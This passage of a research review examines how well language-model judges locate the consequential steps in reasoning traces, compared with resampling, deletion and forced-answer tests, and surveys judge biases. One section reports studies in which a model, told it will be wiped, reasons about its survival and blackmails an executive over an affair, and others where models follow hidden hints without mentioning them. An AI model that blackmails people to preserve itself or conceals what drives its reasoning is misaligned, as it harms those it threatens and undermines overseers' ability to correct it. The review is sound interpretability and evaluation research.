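The best judge did three to four times better than chance, so it got some useful information from the text. But the noise ceiling was about nine times its score on the held-out data and about six times its score on AMC 23. A PR-AUC of 0.065 means that, averaged over the whole search, only about one flagged step in 15 was consequential. Even near the top of the judges' lists, precision was at most 19% in traces with wrong answers and 15% in traces with correct ones.

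Judges did worse when they estimated the probability of the final answer after each step instead of rating the step's effect directly. Du and colleagues subtracted neighbouring estimates to get each step's effect, and every judge, including the largest, scored at chance. This is probably because the true difference between neighbouring steps is usually close to zero, so even small errors in the two estimates can be larger than the difference itself.

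When judges were asked the direct question, their scores rose steadily with model size. A stronger model might therefore do better than Qwen3.6-27B, though the trend covers only four models, all from the same family.

### Trained critics do better on wrong answers

An untrained judge has to guess how a small model tends to behave. To find out how much a judge could learn from examples, Du and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on measured probabilities from other traces. They call the fine-tuned models critics. A critic reads the same text as the judge and predicts the probability of the final answer after each step. Subtracting consecutive predictions gives each step's advantage. This approach failed for the untrained judges but worked best in training.

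The critics' scores depended heavily on whether the trace ended in a wrong or a correct answer.

| Measure | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC, held-out data | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 (both test sets) |
| PR-AUC, AMC 23 | 0.18–0.32 | |
| Noise ceiling for PR-AUC | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, held-out data | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, AMC 23 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.18–0.29 |

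On wrong answers, a critic could be quite useful to someone with time to inspect only a few steps. More than half of the steps in its top 0.5% were consequential, which is about the ceiling set by noise. Precision fell to roughly half the ceiling when the list grew to 2% of steps. On correct answers, the critics' precision was only 3.5 to 5 times chance and 10–20% of the ceiling, not clearly better than that of the untrained judges.

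In correct traces, the critics mostly missed the steps where the model found the right method or caught a mistake, which are the ones that matter. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how a model solved a problem.

### Why the two kinds of answer differ

Du and colleagues suggest that an obvious mistake may be easier to spot than the step that made a solution possible. Another explanation they raise is that a critic can score well on traces with wrong answers by learning to flag the step that states the final answer, without identifying how the model went wrong. That step is often the consequential one, because a model with thinking mode off may produce a wrong answer suddenly at the end.

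The critics could have learned this shortcut because their input included the correct answer. They could detect that a trace had failed and then find the step that stated its answer. Scoring the critics again without the steps that state an answer would show how much the shortcut helped.

A second set of results also points to the shortcut. Du and colleagues repeated the work using the correct answer as the outcome instead of the trace's own answer. Overall scores were lower, and relative to chance, the critics now did at least as well on correct traces as on wrong ones.

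In a trace that ends correctly, the trace's own answer is the correct answer, so the labels should not change. The reversal therefore probably comes from the wrong traces. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of reaching the correct answer and could still give any of several wrong ones. Writing "the answer is 12" settles which wrong answer it gives, so the step greatly affects the trace's own answer. But the step can lower the chance of the correct answer by at most five points, which is below the threshold. The critics lost much of their lead on wrong traces under the new definition, as we would expect if they had mainly learned to find such steps.

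Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show how completely a trained judge can depend on such a cue. They studied runs of an agent that plays text games, in which the creators of a benchmark had inserted one error. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Judges fine-tuned on these runs found the error 99.7–100% of the time, even with only 1.5 billion parameters. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained judges lost at most 9 points.

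The traces Du and colleagues used had no inserted errors, so this exact cue was absent. The example is still a good reason not to treat a trained critic's score as proof that the critic understands which steps matter.

The weak results on correct answers may also have more than one explanation. The critics barely improved with size, with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic doing about as well as a 27-billion-parameter one. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the text contains little usable information about which steps matter. A shortage of examples may also have contributed. The paper's counts imply that at most about a third of the consequential steps in this model's traces came from correct answers, so the critics had fewer of these to learn from. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the untrained judges also did better on wrong answers.

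The pattern was similar for traces from Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode on, only about 0.5% of steps were consequential and the ceiling fell to about 0.3. For these traces, the critics scored 0.037–0.066 on data from the set they had trained on, well above chance but proportionally even further from the ceiling. Du and colleagues left out thinking traces with more than 600 steps, so they did not test critics on the longest ones.

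### Gemini and the removable steps

For their deletion study, Nikankin and colleagues used problems from two sets of maths questions, keeping only those that the model answered correctly with a trace and usually failed without one. All their traces therefore ended in correct answers. Du and colleagues found that a step's importance was hardest to judge from the text in such traces.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge in two ways. In the deletion test, Gemini first listed the steps that did not contribute to the answer, and the researchers removed them. Gemini then ranked the remaining steps by importance. The researchers deleted these one at a time, least important first, and reversed any deletion that stopped the model from answering correctly. A better choice of steps should leave a shorter trace.

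On this test, Gemini's order did worse than random order in all ten combinations of model and problem set, by 5 to 12 percentage points. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on the larger problem set, 41.4% of the steps remained under Gemini's order and 29.2% under random order.

The comparison between Gemini and the random method was uneven. The random method skipped the first stage, treated every step as a candidate for deletion, and checked each deletion against the model, which took much more computing time. The length of the final trace depends on how thoroughly a method searches as well as on how well it ranks the steps, so the result doesn't show that Gemini's judgement was worse than none at all.

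Gemini's first list removed many steps at once. If some of them were useful, the model may have needed more of the remaining steps, and later deletions would then have failed. The method that used internal signals also had two stages, but its first stage could try up to ten cut-offs and check after each whether the model still answered correctly, whereas Gemini supplied a single list. A fairer test would have Gemini rank all the steps, then try deleting them one at a time, as the random method did.

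### Gemini as a classifier

The classification test avoids this problem. For each model and problem set, Gemini labelled 1,500 steps as removable or not, with equal numbers of each. It scored at most 60%, while the probes scored at least 80%.

The reference labels came from the method based on internal signals. A step counted as removable if that method discarded it in the first stage, and as important if it survived to the end. Nikankin and colleagues left the steps in between unlabelled, which should have made the task easier because only the clearest cases remained. But taking the labels from this method may have favoured the probes, which also use the model's internals.

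Nikankin and colleagues addressed this in an appendix by training new probes on labels from the random deletion method, which uses no internal signals to choose steps. These probes were between 74.9% and 82.6% accurate, close to the original results, while probes trained on labels assigned at random scored 50%. The probes had therefore learned something about whether the model could do without a step, not just how the first method ranked steps.

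The control does not settle how the judge compares with the probes, because Nikankin and colleagues did not report Gemini's accuracy on the new labels. Gemini might do better on them, but would have to improve by about 15 points or more to match the probes.

The wording of the prompt may also have lowered Gemini's accuracy. It defined a sentence as removable if "all subsequent sentences remain logically supported" without it, but the labels depend on whether the model still reaches the right answer after losing most of the trace. A model can often redo a calculation or fill a gap in an argument, so a sentence can be necessary to the logic and still removable in practice.

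For example, a complete factorisation of x⁴ + 1/4 was labelled removable, while the fragment "not perfect square." was labelled important. A judge following the prompt could reasonably give each the opposite label.

The probes were also trained on labelled steps, while Gemini received only definitions. Even classifiers based on word counts or sentence embeddings, which are far less able to interpret text than Gemini, generally outperformed it after training on the same labels. Nikankin and colleagues also reported each probe's best test accuracy across its training rounds, which slightly overstates the probes' performance. The result is good evidence against using this prompt with Gemini 2.5 Pro to find removable steps, but it doesn't establish how well a judge would do with examples and a definition that matched the labels.

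### People also misread the links between steps

If careful human readers could identify the important steps, researchers could use their labels to check or train a judge. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested people on a related task. Participants had to identify which earlier step influenced a particular later step, rather than which steps influenced the final answer.

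The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had solved 15 easy school maths problems. Levy and colleagues removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target sentence again. They turned off random sampling so that any change had to come from the removal. Another language model compared the new sentence with the original on a ten-point scale. A score of 2 or less counted as a real change and a score of 8 or more as no change, and they discarded the cases in between. They reviewed 200 sentences by hand and found no errors in the comparisons.

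Each question showed the trace up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target when removed. As a hint, participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. They each answered 50 questions and could earn a bonus for a high score.

On average they got 29.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a measurable difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

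Agreement among the participants helped little. At least half of them chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, and that answer was correct on ten (40%). The abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 produces that figure. Someone guessing on 25 questions would get ten or more right about 7% of the time, so even this result could be luck.

In one example that helps explain the failures, a model is working out how far James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started planning what to calculate instead of listing the facts. A reader would probably choose the sentence that restates the problem and contains the number 60, but removing that sentence made no difference, presumably because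 the number was still in the question.

The participants seem to have looked for the source of the information, while the test measured what made the model write that sentence next. That cause may matter little to the outcome, since the models could solve all these problems anyway. The study is therefore better evidence about how people read the links between steps than about whether they could find the step that decided an answer.

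Participants scored 37.8% on questions about DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9% on those about Qwen3, which is worse than guessing. Each model had only about 25 questions, so the difference may partly reflect which questions Levy and colleagues happened to select. Still, the below-chance score suggests that readers were drawn to plausible but wrong sentences.

Levy and colleagues did not give the test to a judge, so their results can't show whether language models do better or worse than people. The results do mean that agreement with human readers would be weak support for a judge's labels of which steps mattered.

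### Newer judges on related tasks

Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and Qwen3.6-27B is a fairly small open model. Neither is close to the strongest models of late 2026. The available results for newer judges come from related tasks, in which the judge looks for an error or assesses progress.

Newer models can be very good at finding errors in maths. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in thousands of solutions. In a preliminary check on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people had marked the first error, Claude identified the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and came within one step in 94. It also judged 97 of 100 correct solutions to be correct. Claude had a reference solution to compare each step with, which makes the task much easier.

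Claude's score shows that a strong judge can find a particular step in a written argument. But a judge can identify a wrong step from the text and a knowledge of mathematics, because the error doesn't depend on what the model would have done next. To identify a consequential step, the judge also has to know how likely the model was to reach the same answer by another route.

Results on computer-use agents are similarly encouraging. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested judges on whether each action made progress towards a goal. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 97.0% at identifying which part of the task an action was aimed at, compared with 98.4% for people. It came within 3.3 percentage points of human performance at judging whether the agent had completed the steps and subgoals. The judges were scored against human labels, so the results can't reveal influences that people also miss. Some questions also had no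 single right answer. For example, if an action adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably say that it did or did not make progress.

Judges have more trouble finding the cause of a failure in a long run. In Xu and Gao's 30-step game-playing runs, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the inserted error 56–59% of the time without training. That is far better than chance. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the three, did no better than the others. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives results for an older judge, GPT-4o, on failed runs by teams of agents. In one part of the data, GPT-4o named the right agent about 60% of the time but the right step only 7% of the time. A judge can therefore give a plausible general account of a failure and still pick the wrong step.

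These results don't settle whether a frontier judge would do much better on Du and colleagues' labels. Their untrained judges improved with size, which is a reason to expect some progress, but their trained critics did not. Du and colleagues have published their continuations, so other researchers could test a newer judge without repeating the most resource-intensive part of the work.

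## Are the causal tests a fair standard for the judge?

Du and colleagues counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with resampling, and Nikankin and colleagues did so when it disagreed with a deletion test. A defender of the judge can reply that these tests measure different things, so failing one proves little. In the invented trace about the quadratic equation, resampling picked out step 2 and forced answering picked out step 5, so a judge that had to name one step would have failed at least one of the tests.

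The causal tests don't agree closely with each other either. In the study by Bogdan and colleagues, the results of resampling and attention blocking had an average correlation of only 0.20. Noise probably lowered that figure, but it makes little sense to expect a judge to match one causal test far better than another causal test does.

The reply is more convincing for some judges than for others. Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini about logical support but scored its answers on whether the model could do without a step, so Gemini may well have answered a different question from the one it was scored on. Du and colleagues defined advantage precisely in their prompt, so a misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for their judge's low scores.

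### Necessary steps with no advantage

A judge and a resampling test can give different results for the same step and both be right, as in the logic problem that Du and colleagues describe. To evaluate "(false or true) and true", the model has to work out the bracket, so a judge that marks this step as important is right about the argument. The step still has an advantage of zero in the resampling test, because a strong model always gets it right. Du and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, since the step gives no new information about where the model is heading.

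They also derive a formula that connects advantage with the effect of writing something else. Let π be the probability that the model writes this particular step at this point. Comparing the step with only the other steps the model might have written gives the leave-one-out advantage:

A_LOO = A / (1 − π)

Ordinary advantage differs from leave-one-out advantage because it compares the step with an average that includes the step itself. If the model writes the step 90% of the time and its ordinary advantage is 0.05, its leave-one-out advantage is 0.5, which means the chance of reaching the answer would have been 50 percentage points lower if the model had written something else. With a threshold of 0.1 on ordinary advantage, this step doesn't count as consequential, and a judge that flagged it would be scored as raising a false alarm.

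Nobody knows how often this happened in Du and colleagues' data, because they did not measure leave-one-out advantage. They didn't measure it because they would have had to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

However, the leave-one-out advantage is also zero for the logical expression if every continuation succeeds. The step is necessary only in comparison with mistakes that the model almost never makes. A judge can identify that the argument depends on the bracket, but resampling can't detect this unless the model sometimes gets the bracket wrong.

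### Steps that the model writes again

Removing a sentence doesn't remove its idea if the model brings the idea back later. *Thought Branches* studied this in a scenario where a model plays a company's email assistant. The model reads that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. In some traces, it decides to threaten to expose the affair. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations from every sentence.

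The researchers first replaced one sentence at a time, as in *Thought Anchors*. All types of sentence were about equally important by this measure. They then measured each sentence's resilience, the number of times they had to intervene before its content stopped reappearing. If a similar sentence appeared later in a continuation, they resampled from that point and checked again. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds and were the least resilient type in all four models.

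Next, the researchers recalculated importance using only continuations in which the sentence's idea never came back. Self-preservation sentences had almost no effect on the outcome (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan scored higher.

The higher score for plans is hard to interpret. A trace that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle will rarely end in a threat, so selecting such traces raises the score almost by definition. The self-preservation result is more convincing because the same selection still had almost no effect.

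A judge reading one of these traces could easily name survival as the reason for the blackmail. That is a causal claim, so a causal test addresses the same question. However, the test removed sentences only from the trace. The emails about the wipe were still in the prompt, and the model could have responded to them without mentioning survival. *Thought Branches* describes the result as a null finding and doesn't claim to settle whether self-preservation influences these models.

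Models can also recover from much larger disruptions. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited reasoning traces from nine open models. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in each trace, including adding a wrong step and replacing a step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, and sampled eight continuations per edit. In most cases the majority of continuations still reached the correct answer, especially with larger models. All nine models had already solved these problems, which probably made recovery easier.

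Recovery sometimes made the trace more than 200% longer. If a test records only the final answer, a step would count as unimportant even if the model needed pages of extra reasoning to recover from losing it.

### Text the model would not have written

In many tests, researchers insert or alter text instead of letting the model write its own replacement. *Thought Branches* calls an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. To compare the two, the researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some by hand, took others from another model's traces or from a different trace by the same model, and got the rest by resampling at the point of insertion. They repeated the experiment with a whistleblowing scenario and with maths problems.

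The table gives the share of insertions that had no visible effect on the text immediately afterwards.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the first two scenarios, the models ignored off-policy sentences more often than resampled ones. The off-policy sentences also changed the final decision very little on average, while some types of resampled sentence eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. A researcher who used only handwritten edits could have concluded that doubts in the trace hardly matter.

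In maths, by contrast, models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, although resampled sentences still scored highest on a separate measure of local effect size. *Thought Branches* suggests that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Most of the tests used to score judges involve maths, so the objection to artificial text may be weaker for those tests than the blackmail results suggest.

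But even an edit that preserves the meaning can change the answer. Von Recum and colleagues had another language model paraphrase each trace up to a chosen point and checked 100 of the paraphrases by hand. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy, and the models expressed less doubt afterwards. So if a test replaces a step with new wording, some of the measured effect may come from the style rather than the content.

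Forced answering does not change the earlier text, but it is also an intervention. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* acknowledges that its request for an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept reasoning.

### The true-thinking score

Tests that alter one step at a time can miss a step the model uses if an earlier step contains the same result. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to solve this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in them:

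N = P(a* | intact earlier steps, original step) − P(a* | intact earlier steps, altered step)

S = P(a* | altered earlier steps, original step) − P(a* | altered earlier steps, altered step)

True-thinking score = (|N| + |S|) / 2

Here a* is the answer the model gives after its full trace. The researchers force an answer immediately after the step. N measures whether the step is necessary when everything before it is correct. S measures whether the step can lead the model to a* when the earlier numbers are wrong. A correct self-check that repeats an earlier result may have a low N, but it will have a high S if the model relies on it to recover. To alter a step, the researchers add or subtract up to 3 from its numbers, or delete the step if it has none.

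Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". On a set of maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. The two halves of the score often differed for the same step, so a test of necessity alone would have missed steps that could guide the model to its answer.

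"Decorative" is too strong for many of these steps, because the score depends on forced answering. Early in a trace, the model may be unable to answer the problem, whether the latest number is correct or not. Both probabilities are then close to zero, and so is their difference, even if a later calculation uses that number. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. A judge that marks an early calculation as important could be right even if that calculation has a low true-thinking score.

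Zhao and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps together, which largely preserved accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is good evidence that the model could reach its answer without many of the low-scoring steps, but weaker evidence that it did not need them when it wrote the trace, since the remaining steps may contain results from the removed ones.

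### Noise in the measurements

Even a judge that answered the right question would disagree with a noisy test. With 50 continuations on each side of a step and a true probability near 0.5, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.10, so a step with no effect would appear to change the probability by more than 0.1 about a third of the time. Du and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, comparing two neighbouring steps reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations per step, or more than 150,000 for a trace of 400 paragraphs.

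Their method does much better by pooling continuations from neighbouring steps. In simulations, it found the exact step 96% of the time for a change of 0.3, about three quarters of the time for 0.2, and only about half the time for 0.15. It almost never labelled a step in a trace where nothing changed. A consequential label is therefore strong evidence of a real change, but the lack of a label is weaker evidence that a step did nothing. If a judge correctly flagged steps with an advantage of 0.15, about half of those flags would be counted as false alarms.

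### Language models inside the causal tests

Some causal tests also rely on language models or embeddings, and errors in these may explain a disagreement with the judge. *Thought Branches* used embeddings to decide whether a sentence had been replaced by one with a different meaning, and whether its idea had returned. It set the cut-off at the median similarity in its data. The median depends on how similar typical pairs of sentences are, so a pair can fall below it without differing in meaning. The embeddings of "the product is 5" and "the product is −5" may also be nearly identical, although the sign could determine the answer. GPT-4.1-mini classified each reply as blackmail or not and assigned the sentence types.

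Other studies used language models to write the edits. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 distort steps in commonsense questions, which had few numbers to change. Von Recum and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct for the edits that had to fit the earlier trace. If the model changes too much or too little, the test will measure the wrong thing.

Du and colleagues avoid this problem in their main measure because they only need to check whether final answers match. Their approach is the better standard in this respect, but it can't show what would happen if the model never used a particular idea.

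### One decision point or several?

Asking a judge to find the decision point assumes that there is one. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* supports this assumption, since one rise in confidence was usually much larger than any other. *Oops, Wait* (2026) also found that the answer's probability often jumped suddenly, and that it did so consistently when a model reached the correct answer. The word "wait" appeared both before the jump, when the model was more often trying to revise its reasoning, and after the jump, when the model was rechecking a decision it had already made.

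The resampling results are more mixed. Du and colleagues found that the thinking model reached most of its wrong answers gradually. With thinking mode off, sudden rises were slightly more common than gradual ones (48–56% versus 39–46%).

These findings are compatible. Forced-answer confidence can jump when the model finishes a calculation, even if the chance of eventually reaching that answer has been rising for pages. The samples also differ, because *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* in effect excluded wrong answers. Du and colleagues also call a rise "gradual" whenever no single step accounts for at least half of it, so a trace with three equal jumps counts as gradual.

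A smooth rise can cause errors in the causal test as well as in the judge's marks. When Du and colleagues simulated a steady rise over five steps, their method labelled a consequential step in 81% of cases, although no single step was responsible. They estimate that such rises occurred in at most 13% of the thinking model's traces, and in a smaller share of the other models' traces.

*Thought Branches* gives two examples of influence spread over many steps. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter model was given multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured one of the wrong options. The researchers chose 40 traces, one per question, in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer opening sections of each trace into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers each time. The share of answers that matched the hint usually rose gradually,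 with no spike at any one sentence. Across a wider set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A judge asked to mark the step where the hint took effect would usually have no correct step to choose.

In the second example, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The résumés stayed the same, but the names suggested different genders and ethnicities. The researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" had the largest positive effect, raising the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points for one résumé. No group had an average effect of 10 points, the threshold that Du and colleagues use for a single step, though a sentence could have had a larger effect in a particular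 trace.

The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always preceded a rejection but had very little effect on the outcome, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. A judge might reasonably mark this sentence as the decision because it states the answer. But the names on the résumés affected the decision mainly through many earlier sentences. In a regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black female and White male names on average, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

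Some researchers therefore track the answer over the whole trace. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) represents a trace as a sequence of probability distributions over the final answer, one for each point in the reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forces an answer after every step and measures how the answers change. Either approach can represent a sudden decision, a slow drift or several reversals.

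### What a fair comparison must fix in advance

Researchers who choose a causal test after seeing the judge's labels may be able to find one that the judge fails and another that it passes. They should choose the test beforehand, based on what they want to know. They can resample to find where an outcome became likely, or remove steps to find what the model could do without. The judge's prompt should describe the quantity that the test measures and specify whether the outcome is the correct answer or the model's own answer.

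Researchers should also set rules for the intervention that specify whether a deleted idea may return, whether the model must write the replacement itself, and how to determine whether two steps mean the same thing. They should divide the trace into the same steps for the judge and the test.

Researchers also need to set the smallest effect they care about and run enough continuations to detect it. If a step's estimate is too uncertain to show whether its effect is above or below that size, they can leave the step out of the score. The judge should be able to name several steps or none, and when the probability rises over a stretch of the trace, researchers should accept that stretch as the answer.

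Running a second causal test on some of the same traces would show how much agreement to expect from the judge. If the two tests share only half of their top-ranked steps, a judge that shares half of its top-ranked steps with one test matches that test about as well as the other test does.

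## Judge bias, shared errors and circular evidence

Running a causal test on every labelled trace takes a lot of compute, so researchers often support judge labels in easier ways, such as having several judges vote or showing that a probe can learn the labels. This support is weak if the judges share a bias, or if the result used to confirm the labels depends on those same labels.

### Knowing how the trace ends

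A judge that reads the whole trace has the model's final answer in its input. It may therefore mark the steps that led to that answer as decisive, even if the model would almost certainly have reached it without them. It may also place the model's commitment too early. For example, it may mark "maybe it's 19" as a decision because the final answer was 19, although the model might have dropped the idea in half of its continuations from that point.

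People show hindsight bias, which means they overestimate how likely an outcome was once they know it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites similar signs in language models, including shifts in how models compared clinical timelines once they knew the outcome. Its own experiment separates a forecast made before the outcome from an attempt to reconstruct that forecast afterwards, with and without an instruction to ignore the outcome. This work concerns judgement in general, and nobody appears to have measured the bias when models mark decision points.

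Resampling would make it fairly easy to measure how much a trace's ending affects the judge's ratings, because continuations from the same step often end in different answers. Researchers could show the judge the same step once with a successful ending and once with a failed one, and ask each time how much the step changed the chance of a correct answer. The true change is the same in both cases, so a difference between the ratings would have to come from the ending.

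Knowing that the answer is right can also make a judge less critical of the steps. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this judge bias as "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores faulty steps and looks only at the final result. Such a judge could miss both a mistake in a trace and the later step that repaired it.

A misleading cue can sway a judge even when it has access to the evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen an incorrect negative verdict from a supposed expert. It marked the run as a failure with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave 0.99. An earlier label in the prompt could influence a decision-point judge in the same way.

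### Words that look like a turning point

A judge may mark a step because it contains a word such as "wait", regardless of what the step does. In the invented trace about the quadratic equation, such a judge would mark step 5, which begins with "Wait" and does matter. But it could miss step 2, where the model switches to a better method without expressing doubt. In a longer trace, it would also mark every self-check that changed nothing.

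*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases such as "wait, let me think" significantly influenced which answer a judge chose, an effect it calls "superficial reflection bias". Special system prompts reduced the biases it studied by up to 19% on preference questions and up to 14% on factual questions.

More encouragingly, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were more robust to every bias it tested when they reasoned before giving a verdict. These included biases from an answer's position, length and irrelevant details, but not from phrases of reflection, so the two findings are compatible.

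The evidence for decision points is only indirect. The inflection points that Gemini marked for Boppana and colleagues often did not match changes in the probe's prediction, but the probe may have been wrong. A direct test would remove "Wait" from a step that changes course, add it to a routine calculation, and check whether the judge's labels change.

### Recognising a bad step and finding it

When judges compare two answers, they often prefer the one in a particular position. A judge that searches through the many steps of a trace may instead favour early or late steps. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, although its judges were looking for errors, not decision points.

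Mittal and Arike took 450 maths solutions from PRM800K, with a median of 13 steps, in which people had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle part of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. In the first task, the judge was given the altered step and everything before it, and had to decide whether the step followed. In the second, it was given the whole solution and had to identify the first step that didn't follow, or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

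| Judge | Recognised the bad step | False alarms on single steps | Named the exact step | False alarms on whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the three judges at recognising a bad step (94.7%) but lowest at locating one, so a researcher who chose it for its recognition score would have had the weakest judge for locating steps. o4-mini ranked second at recognising bad steps and first at locating them.

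False alarms explain much of this reversal. DeepSeek recognised more bad steps partly because it rejected more steps of every kind, and its lead over o4-mini was not statistically significant. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the recognition rate gives 81.6% for o4-mini, 71.3% for GPT-4.1 and 65.1% for DeepSeek, the same order as for naming the exact step. The results show that a recognition rate means little without a false-alarm rate, but not that locating a step requires a different kind of judge.

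All three judges were also much worse at locating an error than at detecting one. They reported an error in 88–94% of the altered solutions but identified the right step in only 56–68%. They reported errors in 40–55% of the solutions that had none.

When the judges named a step, they tended to choose one that was too early, by an average of 0.4 to 1.2 steps. These averages include correct choices, and o4-mini was right in about 72% of the solutions where it reported an error, so its wrong choices must have been about four steps early on average. The design may explain a small part of this, because the altered steps were on average slightly later than the middle of the solution, so even random wrong guesses would tend to be early. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges stop at the first suspicious step. That would fit the high rate of false alarms, since a false alarm early in the solution would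 end the search before the judge reached the real error.

A judge looking for a decision point has to search in the same way, but has no logical contradiction to guide it. If it stops at the first plausible candidate, it will mark the decision too early. A cautious prompt can make it mark the decision too late, as probably happened for Boppana and colleagues, so researchers can't assume the error always goes in one direction. Newer judges are better at finding errors, at least when they have a reference solution, but it is unknown whether they still favour early steps.

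The altered steps that o4-mini recognised as bad contained more mathematical symbols than those it accepted, which more often contained procedural phrases such as "let" or "just need". This is a concern for decision points because a step that changes the method is often a plain sentence with no symbols to check.

### The judge's own answer

A judge may solve the problem itself and compare the trace with its own solution. If it sees only part of the trace, it may then predict the answer before the text gives any sign of it, so the model appears to commit to an answer earlier than it did. If it rates the importance of steps, it may favour those that its own solution needed, including steps that the model was always going to write. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model, the step where the trace went wrong will look normal to it.

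In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much shared mistakes could distort a judge's scores. They graded 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using one model, the judge, as the answer key. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them, while more accurate models scored too low. This simulates a judge that relies entirely on its own answers, so it doesn't show how often a judge with an ordinary prompt would do the same.

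Boppana and colleagues told their judge not to solve the question, but did not test whether it followed that instruction. This bias is therefore plausible but unmeasured for decision points.

### Text from similar models

Researchers sometimes avoid using a model to judge its own text, but a different model is not necessarily neutral. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges decided whether answers written by 39 models were correct, without seeing a reference solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%) on a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

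Across all the judges, a model's score had an average correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the judge. Much of this correlation reflects ability, since capable models resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They acknowledge that these results don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

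A judge that is similar to the model it is marking could be better or worse at finding decision points. It might treat familiar reasoning as sound and overlook the mistake that determined a trace's outcome. But to rate a step's importance, the judge has to predict what the model would have done otherwise, and a similar judge might predict that better. In their main test, Du and colleagues used only Qwen models to judge traces from other Qwen models, so the study can't separate these effects.

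Reading a judge's explanations does not reliably reveal any of these biases. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges preferred answers labelled as recent, and answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to a language model, but they rarely mentioned the labels in their written reasons. A judge's explanation, like a reasoning trace, can leave out what influenced the verdict.

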